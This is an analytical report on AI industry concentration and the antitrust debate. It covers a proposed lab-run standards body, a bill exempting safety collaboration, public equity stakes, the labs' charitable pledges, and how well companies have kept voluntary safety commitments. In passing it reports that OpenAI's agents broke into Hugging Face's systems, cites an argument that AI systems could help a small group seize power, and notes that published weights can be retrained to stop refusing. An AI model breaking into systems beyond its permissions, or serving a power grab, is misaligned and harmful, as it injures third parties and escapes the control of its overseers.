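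That proposal is hard to reconcile with the agency Amodei called for in June, which could block dangerous models. It also fits only half of the critics' theory, because if it is a case of capture, it protects the leaders from the government rather than from competitors. Ferguson and Gomez worry about rules too heavy for newcomers, but Anthropic's draft would make it harder for the government to restrain anyone, and a start-up would presumably get the same protection.

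The government has not always done what the leading labs wanted. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and it lifted the controls at the end of the month. A fully captured government would not have taken a leading company's best products off the market.

It is also hard to infer a company's motive from its support for regulation. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena's readers little more than that large developers and safety advocates both favour disclosure and third-party audits. A lab would take that position whether it feared an accident or wanted to burden its rivals. Lobbying against exemptions for small companies would be stronger evidence of a wish to burden rivals, since such exemptions help a large lab's competitors a lot and have little effect on its own safety record.

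### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The three labs' plan for their own safety body raises all of these worries. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He suggested either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). He wrote that industry would probably have to provide most of the money, because the body would need top technical staff and enough compute for large-scale testing.

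His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. Although FINRA is private, a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it and approves its rules.

The government considered a similar idea. Lau and colleagues note a Bloomberg report of 17 July that the administration might set up an independent regulator on the FINRA model. The idea then stalled because, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of the same reporting, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang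 of Nvidia had publicly opposed the plan. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach agreement within the industry before the government did more.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

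This history complicates the charge of capture. The three labs first wanted a body with federal oversight, and two other large companies helped stop it. If the labs had only wanted to write their own rules, they would have had no reason to ask for federal oversight. But the plan that survived resembles FINRA with no government oversight and no specified enforcement powers, both of which limit FINRA's members.

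The planned tasks, as 李 lists them, are to:

- support third-party testing of models before deployment
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- work out how labs should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors and the organisations they work for

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI, the US government's testing body, already does some of this work, but some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models. Certifying auditors may matter more for competition than testing models. The White House Accord calls for each signatory to have an independent auditor, and a body set up by the leading labs could end up deciding who qualifies.

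Who could join SAFA was also undecided. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though SAFA could cover them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would write the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluation. A small open-model developer left out of the first round would avoid the cost of testing, but by the time its models qualified, its competitors might have settled the tests, the reporting rules and the list of approved auditors. Some people in the industry told The Information that they feared such a barrier to entry.

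Meta's absence would be partly its own choice. Zuckerberg had rejected industry-wide coordination on safety and argued that each company should answer for its own products. Days after ETV Bharat described that position, he signed an accord that commits Meta to meet regularly with its competitors on standards and best practices.

One news aggregator stated in October 2026 that SAFA had launched, but as of early December no reliable source had confirmed this, so it is safest to treat SAFA as a plan. Its membership rules will be better evidence of whether Gomez was right than its name or its chief executive. SAFA would be hard to call a cartel if it let small and open-model developers vote on the standards.

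### From shared warnings to an agreed slowdown

Antitrust law limits what rivals can agree on, whatever their motives. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal almost automatically. They judge most exchanges of technical information case by case, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

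Sharing a safety method normally leaves every company free to compete. If one lab discovers a prompt that makes chatbots explain how to build a weapon and tells its rivals, each of them fixes its own model and still decides independently what to train, when to release it and what to charge. Customers get safer products and have as many to choose from as before.

Agreeing to slow down is different because the companies would be limiting what they produce. If two labs agree that neither will release a stronger model before March, their customers have to wait, and neither lab has to worry about the other getting ahead. The agreement might prevent a disaster, but it would also resemble a pact between two carmakers to postpone their new models, and a court would want to know why customers had to wait.

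Shared tests fall somewhere between the two. Agreeing on a test is ordinary standard-setting, which antitrust law often permits. If the labs also agree not to release any model that fails, they limit output. If they impose the test on a competitor that had no say in designing it, they can exclude that competitor.

Amodei raised the legal problem in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for a deliberate slowdown. He wrote that the US government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Chris Lehane, however, said the company could discuss safety with Anthropic and Google without one.

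The two positions are compatible if they concern different kinds of cooperation. Lehane was talking about safety work between three companies, which existing law probably allows. The Indian Express reported that several antitrust experts pointed to an earlier statement by the US authorities that companies may share information about cybersecurity. Amodei also wanted companies to coordinate the pace of development, which is much closer to a limit on output. Some experts thought even this needed no new law, because existing doctrines leave room for cooperation to prevent a catastrophe.

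Supporters of an exemption answer that a defence in court is of little use to a researcher who needs to warn a competitor today. An article in Just Security argues that antitrust analysis depends heavily on the facts and takes lawyers time, which can put busy researchers off asking for permission. In-house lawyers can't confidently let researchers contact their counterparts at other labs directly. This is a good argument for clear rules on warnings, but a much weaker one for exempting an agreed slowdown, which companies would negotiate over weeks with their lawyers present.

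On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Hassabis, Musk and Sam Altman had all endorsed Amodei's call within days.

Public agreement with an essay is weak evidence of a pact. Under the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough. According to Stan, Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down. Anthropic later announced a delay in its own training. Neither company broke section 1 of the Sherman Act if each made its decision alone, but their announcements could be evidence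 against them if they had traded promises in private.

| What the labs do | What each lab still decides alone | Main antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| One lab warns others about a weakness | Training, release dates and prices | Low, unless the exchange also covers commercial plans |
| Several labs adopt a common safety test | Whether to release a model that fails | Moderate: the test may favour those who designed it |
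| Several labs agree to delay their models | Prices, but not the timing of the delayed models | High: it limits output |
| One lab delays its own model | Everything | Low: there is no agreement |

An agreed slowdown could help small rivals, because if three leaders stop for six months, everyone else has six months to catch up. Customers would lose more than competitors, since the best products would arrive later and the leaders would face less pressure to cut prices or improve. The slowdown would protect the leaders mainly if it also bound outsiders, through a law or a standard that customers insist on. That may be why Ferguson objected most to the combination of new regulations and an exemption.

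### The proposed exemption

A bill containing an exemption was already before Congress when Amodei asked for one. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026, with a companion effort in the House. Google and several AI safety groups endorsed it, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Schiff's office. The sponsors' main example was distillation, in which a foreign lab sends a model millions of queries and trains a cheaper rival on the answers. The bill would let American labs warn one another about such attacks.

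Under the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026), companies could exchange information or assistance about serious AI security risks, such as AI help with biological weapons or a loss of human control, without telling the government. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, but only after sending the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the proposed restriction. In either case, a company that claimed the exemption in court would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its conduct had another purpose.

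The sponsors describe the guardrails as strict, and the burden of proof is serious, but the guardrails have gaps, and the widest concern slowdowns. The bill would not excuse price-fixing, dividing up a market, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information, but these exclusions apply only to the clause on sharing information, not to the clause on agreed delays. The Justice Department would also have to keep the companies' notices secret, so a customer or start-up harmed by an agreed delay might never learn that a notice had been filed.

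An earlier version gave competition authorities more power. In June, Representative Bob Latta proposed a nearly identical exemption in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026). Companies would have had to notify both the FTC and the attorney general, and either could have removed the protection by determining that the companies were engaging unreasonably in anticompetitive acts. The July bill does not require them to notify the FTC. To stop a slowdown by companies that have proved their good faith and purpose, the attorney general would have to show that it was likely to increase AI security risks overall, even if it harmed competition.

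Senators also tried to put an exemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that they had secured a narrow version earlier in the year. It had not become law by early December, when Congress was still working on the bill, and there is no reliable report that it was included in a final text. By then, the most visible AI dispute over the bill was about export controls on chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) traces the push for them to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive.

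Opposition had grown in the meantime. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies were asking whether a waiver would strengthen the largest firms. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. It described the exemption as broad, although Amodei had called his narrow. The companies' critics and supporters often seem to have had different proposals in mind, either a narrow exemption for conversations about safety or a broad one that covers a coordinated slowdown.

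The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts this question in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could reassure companies' lawyers that sharing a warning about a jailbreak is legal, without promising protection to companies that agree to hold back their products. It would address most of the concern raised in Just Security, with less risk to competition than an exemption.

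### What exclusion has happened so far

The critics have shown that the leading labs already have better access to rule-making than their rivals. The labs commented on a draft standard that the public couldn't see, three of them began designing a standards body without settling who else could join, and the Frontier Model Forum has admitted only frontier developers since 2023.

Exclusion from the market is still a prediction. In their reported remarks, neither Ferguson nor Gomez named a company that had closed, lost a contract or dropped a model because it couldn't afford to match the commitments. The $20 million audit cost is an invented figure, and a real estimate would need the accounts of companies that have paid for an audit. The claims in the subscribers' lawsuit are allegations. SAFA, the exemption and a law based on the Accord might each create a barrier, but none was in force in early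 December 2026.

The absence of harmed competitors is weak reassurance, since the Accord was barely two months old. Even so, the best testimony to date that competitors are not being excluded comes from Ferguson himself. In August, a month before he spoke of barriers to entry, he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He cited almost weekly releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and said that the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling. His examples were all large companies, so they are better evidence of rivalry among the leaders than of room for newcomers. He saw the greater danger in chips, energy and construction, where existing monopolies could squeeze the companies that build AI.

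## The case that concentration needs other remedies

Ferguson's concern about chips and energy leads to a third view, that the commitments are mostly irrelevant to concentration. A few companies dominate AI because they control computing power, capital, data and access to customers, and a safety report doesn't change how much of these any company has. People who hold this view think efforts to reduce concentration should address its sources directly.

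Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes how an early lead in compute reinforces itself. A company with many chips can train better models, which attract customers and developers, whose payments buy more chips. The same company may also run the cloud that its rivals rent, put its own model into widely used office software and learn from the data that users generate. A customer might then choose among five AI models that all run in one company's data centres, so counting models would overstate how open the market is.

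Marciniak, a physicist at the University of Gdańsk, uses existing studies in his narrative review to show how concentration works. He doesn't measure how much each source contributes or discuss the labs' safety commitments. But competition authorities have come to a similar diagnosis. In a joint statement in July 2024, the European Commission, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the US Justice Department and the FTC listed specialised chips, computing power, large amounts of data and technical expertise as inputs that a few companies might come to control. In January 2025, FTC staff who had studied the cloud companies' deals with OpenAI and Anthropic reported that such deals could make it expensive for a lab to change cloud provider, and could give the cloud company sensitive information about the lab's technology and business.

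Neither list of causes includes safety commitments. They could still contribute to concentration if, for example, a standards body run by three labs shut out a fourth, but their effect is probably small compared with the cost of chips. In the invented example of the start-up that spends $500 million on training, the audit added only 4 per cent.

### Remedies that move capability

The simplest remedy is to give researchers computing power. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that opened fully in July 2025, cost the British government £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Marciniak wants more such machines so that universities can reproduce the labs' claims and look for risks without depending on the companies they are checking. Cloud companies give academics free computing time, but he warns that this may steer them toward research that suits the provider's platform.

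Isambard-AI is much smaller than the machines the leading labs use. Elon Musk's xAI had 100,000 Nvidia chips in its first Memphis data centre in 2024. A training run that used all of them for three months would take Isambard-AI more than four and a half years, assuming equally fast chips and no other users. A machine of that size can help academics check the leading labs, but it isn't enough to make a university one of them. Buying it also sends public money to Nvidia, which already has the strongest position in AI chips.

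Merger control can stop a dominant company from buying its suppliers or rivals, but it can do little about one that grows by selling its own products. Nvidia agreed in 2020 to pay $40 billion for Arm, a British company whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors license. The FTC sued to block the purchase in December 2021, and the companies abandoned the deal two months later. Arm stayed independent, but Nvidia kept what it already had and went on to dominate AI chips by selling its own.

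Merger review can also miss partnerships. In March 2025 the CMA closed an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested about $13 billion. It found that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, so the merger rules didn't apply. Marciniak wants authorities to consider reserved computing capacity, cloud dependence and access to models together when they review such deals. But a stricter authority could block investment that creates competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic both needed billions from cloud companies to reach the frontier, and without those deals there might be fewer frontier labs.

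To make it cheaper to leave a cloud provider, the European Union's Data Act bans charges for switching from 12 January 2027. But a hospital that has built its systems and trained its staff around one cloud will still have to pay for rebuilding and retraining. Marciniak considers a right to move data "largely formal" without compatible formats and affordable transfer. He suggests that public bodies use their buying power and refuse to sign contracts that lack documented interfaces and a credible exit plan.

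Open-weight release spreads capability faster than any of these. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and sell it. Other companies got a strong model without paying to train one. They still had to run it, and at one byte per parameter the weights alone fill 671 gigabytes of memory. Many users will rent that hardware from the big cloud companies, so some of the money will go to companies that already hold much of the capital. The most serious objection is about safety, because a developer can't recall published weights, and users can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

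### A public stake in the labs

People who neither build nor buy AI gain little directly from any of this. Part-ownership of the companies could pay them something. The US government already has a stake in the chipmaker Intel. In 2025 it converted $11.1 billion of subsidies into nearly 10 per cent of the company, without taking board seats, according to *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026). In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every American citizen a share in AI-driven growth.

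By July, Sam Altman was suggesting that each leading lab give 5 per cent of its equity to a public fund. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, citing the Financial Times, described the talks as early and noted that the plan would need Congress to act. Anthropic had reportedly taken no part in similar talks a month before. Senator Bernie Sanders would take half of each company, with seats on its board (Chivers, 2026, *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*), and would collect it through a one-time tax paid in stock (Mint, *Trump's AI wealth plan*). Dario Amodei has instead proposed a universal basic income funded by taxes on AI firms.

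A 5 per cent stake would bring each citizen little money. At OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.4 trillion, the stake would be worth $70 billion, or about $200 for each of some 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 4 per cent of its value a year, each person would receive about $8. A 50 per cent stake would pay each person about $80. Stakes in several labs would pay more, but the payments would become large only if the companies grew many times over.

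Critics quoted by Thubron also worry that the government would be both shareholder and regulator. If an order to withdraw a dangerous model cut a $1.4 trillion company's value by a tenth, the public's 5 per cent stake would lose $7 billion. A fund that owned only the leading labs would also lose money whenever a newcomer beat them, which might make a government less keen on competition. OpenAI's version of the fund would partly avoid this because it could also invest in the many firms that use AI.

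Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics of government stakes overlook their "civic dividends". That defence suits Sanders's plan better than Altman's, because board seats would give the public's representatives a say in what a lab does, while a passive holding like the one in Intel brings in money but does not change who makes the decisions.

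### What OpenAI has promised about power and profit

The labs have made promises about distribution, but outsiders can enforce few of them. The firmest are those that the attorneys general of California and Delaware extracted from OpenAI when it restructured in 2025.

OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". This promise covers how people use the technology and does not limit OpenAI's own size. More unusually, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and gets close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI here means highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than humans. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

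OpenAI would presumably decide for itself whether a rival qualified for its promise to stop competing and start helping, and the two would have to agree on the details. Keeping the promise would also make capability more concentrated, because the leading project would lose a competitor and gain OpenAI's help. The clause is meant to prevent a reckless race late in AI development, not to limit concentration.

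The attorneys general required OpenAI's new for-profit company to adopt the Charter. But *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the critics' coalition Not For Private Gain, points out that the Charter's promise to stop and assist is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, and would have to be there to bind the company legally. The principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 mention neither the promise nor the Charter. Altman writes in them that he expects periods of collaboration with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems, which is much vaguer than the promise. He doesn't say that the new principles replace the old ones.

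Euronews (2026) compares the two documents and highlights the newer one's emphasis on giving everyone access to AI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* notes that this vision lacks a variety of competing providers. Even if a billion people used OpenAI's models, a single company would still decide what those models do.

The cap on investors' profits could have moved far more money. When OpenAI set up its commercial arm in 2019, it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. Profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The restructuring removed the caps and gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, 26 per cent of the shares. Before that, the nonprofit had held about 2 per cent, plus its claim on profits above the caps.

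The Foundation therefore gets more than it would have under the old caps if OpenAI is very successful, but less if OpenAI is extremely successful. Suppose the investors' caps added up to $1 trillion (an invented figure). If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion in total, the caps would leave nothing for the nonprofit, while a 26 per cent stake would earn it $260 billion. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the caps would leave the nonprofit $4 trillion, while the stake would earn it $1.3 trillion. The two arrangements would give it the same amount at a total payout of about $1.35 trillion.

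This calculation leaves out the old 2 per cent and a warrant that gives the Foundation more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. As of November 2025 OpenAI had not disclosed the warrant's size or the details of the caps, so Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the public had lost by the exchange. But the caps would have paid the public most if a single lab had captured an enormous share of the world's income, the outcome that people worried about concentrated capital fear most.

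The OpenAI Foundation's stake is at least a real asset. At the end of 2025 it consisted of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That makes the Foundation the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025 per cent of its holdings, although it had held the new stake for only two months. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, announced that the Foundation would initially focus on a $25 billion commitment to health and to protection against AI's risks, but didn't say when it would spend the money.

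The Foundation also has some power over decisions. Its safety committee can halt a model's release, and the company's directors may consider only the charitable mission when deciding safety and security matters. The attorneys general can intervene if the Foundation neglects these duties. However, Not For Private Gain found that, with one exception, the same people sat on both boards. The warrant could also tempt them to favour speed when caution would serve the public better.

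### Anthropic's pledges

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give 80 per cent of their shares in the company to charity. Sataua (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, that the company's stock-market filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. When the shares were listed in November, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, the pledge was worth $112 billion (KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, warns that the value of Anthropic's giving depends on its share price. The founders have not decided when or to whom they will give.

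If the founders keep their pledge in full, they will give up a great deal of money but very little control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a company that the founders own together holds a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善* explains that a founder has a say in how that share votes as long as he or she keeps 2 per cent of the ordinary shares he or she held at the listing. The founders could therefore give away 98 per cent of those ordinary shares and still direct the special share's votes.

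A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic serves as a check by electing a majority of the company's board. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic also committed 5 per cent of its own shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by 50 per cent above a set baseline. At the listing valuation, the first 5 per cent would be worth $75 billion. The fund might give to charities or pay groups of people directly, and Anthropic mentions workers who lose out to AI as one concern.

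The fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns. A nonprofit foundation would have to pay out a minimum share of its assets every year and file public tax returns. Anthropic wanted the freedom to switch between kinds of giving, but under this structure "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary", according to Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University (The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*). Until the fund pays somebody, its shares stay inside the Anthropic group. Phil Buchanan, head of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the plan but told the Associated Press that he wouldn't get too excited until he saw evidence of what was happening (Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*).

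### Whether a few labs are safer than many

Some people who worry about AI accidents would rather not spread capability at all. Three labs can settle a safety problem through three bilateral conversations, while twenty labs would need 190. Each additional lab is also another place where someone could steal a dangerous model. If each lab had an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious leak each year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6 per cent with three labs and 33 per cent with twenty.

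Competition may also make each lab less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Precautions slow a team down, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. In the model, adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks helps a team more than skill does. The danger also rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities, so more openness between labs may not make a race safer.

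The model assumes that the first powerful AI decides everything, and the leak calculation assumes that all labs are equally secure. More importantly, neither includes the harm a lab could do on purpose. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove a safeguard against tyranny. Anyone who wants to seize power has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems doing the same work might not refuse, and a small group with sole access to the best ones would have an advantage that nobody else could match. On this argument, having fewer labs increases the danger.

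Having few labs also doesn't guarantee that they will be careful. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, one of the best-funded labs in the world. If only one lab had frontier models, outsiders would have no comparable system to check its claims or defend themselves when it made a mistake. Marciniak's worst case is a service that people need from a provider they can't replace, with opaque decisions and no effective review. A single lab could fit that description however careful it was.

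The case for keeping capability concentrated is strongest against publishing the weights of models that could help someone build a biological weapon. It is much weaker against public compute on the scale of Isambard-AI. It hardly applies to sharing profits or giving outsiders the right to stop a release, since neither gives anyone else access to a dangerous model. A country could therefore accept having only a few frontier labs and still spread their profits and the power to stop releases more widely.

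## Whether the labs keep their promises

Most of the benefits defenders expect from the commitments depend on companies keeping them. So does part of the critics' case, because a standard that the leading labs ignore is unlikely to spread to their rivals. The record since 2023 is mixed. Companies have mostly kept easy promises, such as joining a forum, and a majority of the Seoul signatories have published a safety framework. The record is much worse on two harder promises, OpenAI's to devote a fifth of its compute to safety research and Anthropic's to stop development if its safeguards fell behind.

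### Scores for the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that joined the 2023 commitments. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the original text. For example, a company could earn a point for including AI systems in its bug bounty programme or for restricting model weights to staff who need access.

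Two of the researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, 480 scores in all. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments, such as "advance privacy" with no description of what would count as doing so. The team used only documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024 and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

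On average, companies met about 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30, or 83 per cent, ahead of Anthropic (80 per cent), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had joined only five months before the cut-off. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only five reported safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk on the White House list.

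The mean is slightly inflated. Eight of the companies didn't make models that produce sound or images, so they had nothing to watermark, yet they received full marks on all four watermarking indicators. Without those 32 points, the mean falls to 50 per cent.

The promise to share information had four indicators, with very different results:

- 100 per cent of the companies belonged to a forum for sharing information
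- 56.3 per cent (nine companies) shared information with other companies beyond what they told the public
- 43.8 per cent (seven) belonged to a forum that shares information about risks
- 12.5 per cent (two) shared non-public information with the government

The perfect score means less than it seems to, because every company earned that point by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), and the researchers found no evidence that members gave the government private information there. The two companies that did share information with the government, OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed agreements giving the institute access to their models. Far more companies could therefore show that they shared information with one another than with a public body, which fits the critics' worry about clubs of competitors.

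The better figure for the average score on model-weight security is 17 per cent, which Wang and colleagues give in their abstract. Their results section gives 22.9 per cent because the score tables award Palantir full marks. But the text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero and says that no company got full marks. With Palantir at zero, the average is 16.7 per cent. The abstract of the published version still gives 17 per cent, along with an overall mean of 52 per cent.

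Even the correct figure doesn't show that the companies' security was poor. A company that protects its weights well has good reason not to describe how. Apart from the promise to publish reports, the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence of what they had done, so a zero can mean a company did nothing or acted privately.

A high score doesn't show that the promise changed anything. OpenAI had outside experts attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House it would do such testing. To measure the effect of the promise, researchers would need a comparable company that hadn't made it, or records of decisions that the promise altered. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have done, partly to help separate new behaviour from what they would have done anyway.

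### Whether large companies comply better

The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024 took the top six places, averaging 74.4 per cent against 40.7 per cent for the other ten. The individual scores don't fit the idea that rich companies can afford to comply and smaller ones can't. Apple, one of the most valuable companies in the world, came last. Nvidia and Salesforce each scored 50 per cent, while Anthropic, which was much smaller than any of the three at the time, came second.

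A company's type of business probably matters more than its size. Forum members train frontier models, and most of the commitments were written for such companies. For example, a promise to guard model weights means little to a firm that mostly builds products on other companies' models.

Membership itself also earns points, since companies share information about risks through the Forum, but this explains only a little of the gap. Without the two indicators on sharing with other companies and belonging to a forum that shares risks, the gap narrows from about 34 percentage points to just over 30. The Forum's technical advice may have helped its members comply, or companies that already took safety seriously may have been more likely to join. One set of scores for 16 companies isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

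Early signatories also scored higher. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6 per cent. But six of the first seven were Forum members, and the seventh, Inflection, scored only 37 per cent. Inflection's score is hard to interpret because Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024.

This evidence doesn't show whether safety commitments shut out smaller competitors. Wang and colleagues recorded what companies disclosed, not what they spent. A low score might reflect the cost of compliance, but it might equally reflect indifference, secrecy or a promise that didn't suit the company.

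### The Seoul frameworks

The main Seoul promise, to publish a safety framework, is easier to check because it came with a deadline, the Paris summit in February 2025. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

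Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they made the promise. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, around the time of the summit. METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, and the total was still twelve nine months later.

According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had not published the promised safety policy by December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its own devices, but METR counted neither as the promised policy. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also reports that eight companies broke the promise, including all three Chinese signatories. By the summer of 2026, Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published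 a full framework.

Money doesn't explain this record either. Samsung and IBM are enormous but did not publish a framework, while Magic, a small American start-up that builds coding tools, did.

A lab can publish a framework without making a firm promise in it. The labs promised in Seoul to hold back a model whose risks can't be contained, but METR found conditions for halting deployment in only nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. Cohere's framework had neither.

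Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve documents for SaferAI, a risk management group, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8.

Those industries have had decades to develop their methods, so the standard is demanding for AI companies. But a company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so the labs could do much better by copying one another. Stelling and colleagues also point out that phrases such as "may consider" prevent outsiders from telling whether a company has kept its word. A lab that commits only to consider a pause may still have complied if it trains the model anyway.

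### OpenAI's fifth of its compute

OpenAI made a much more specific promise in July 2023, the month of the White House commitments. It set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing six people familiar with the team's work, that the team never got close to the promised 20 per cent. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, including requests for spare capacity between quarterly budgets. In May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. One of the two, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling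 for compute". In April 2026 Tech Brew described a New Yorker report that put the team's share at about 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. His sources were anonymous, partly because some feared losing shares in the company. They disagreed about when the trouble over compute began, but all confirmed that the team never received anything close to 20 per cent.

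The promise was also hard to measure. Suppose, purely for illustration, that OpenAI had secured 50,000 chips by July 2023. Safety research would get 10,000 of them in each of the four years on the most generous reading, but only 2,500 at 5 per cent a year. One of Kahn's sources said the wording could have allowed OpenAI to provide 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

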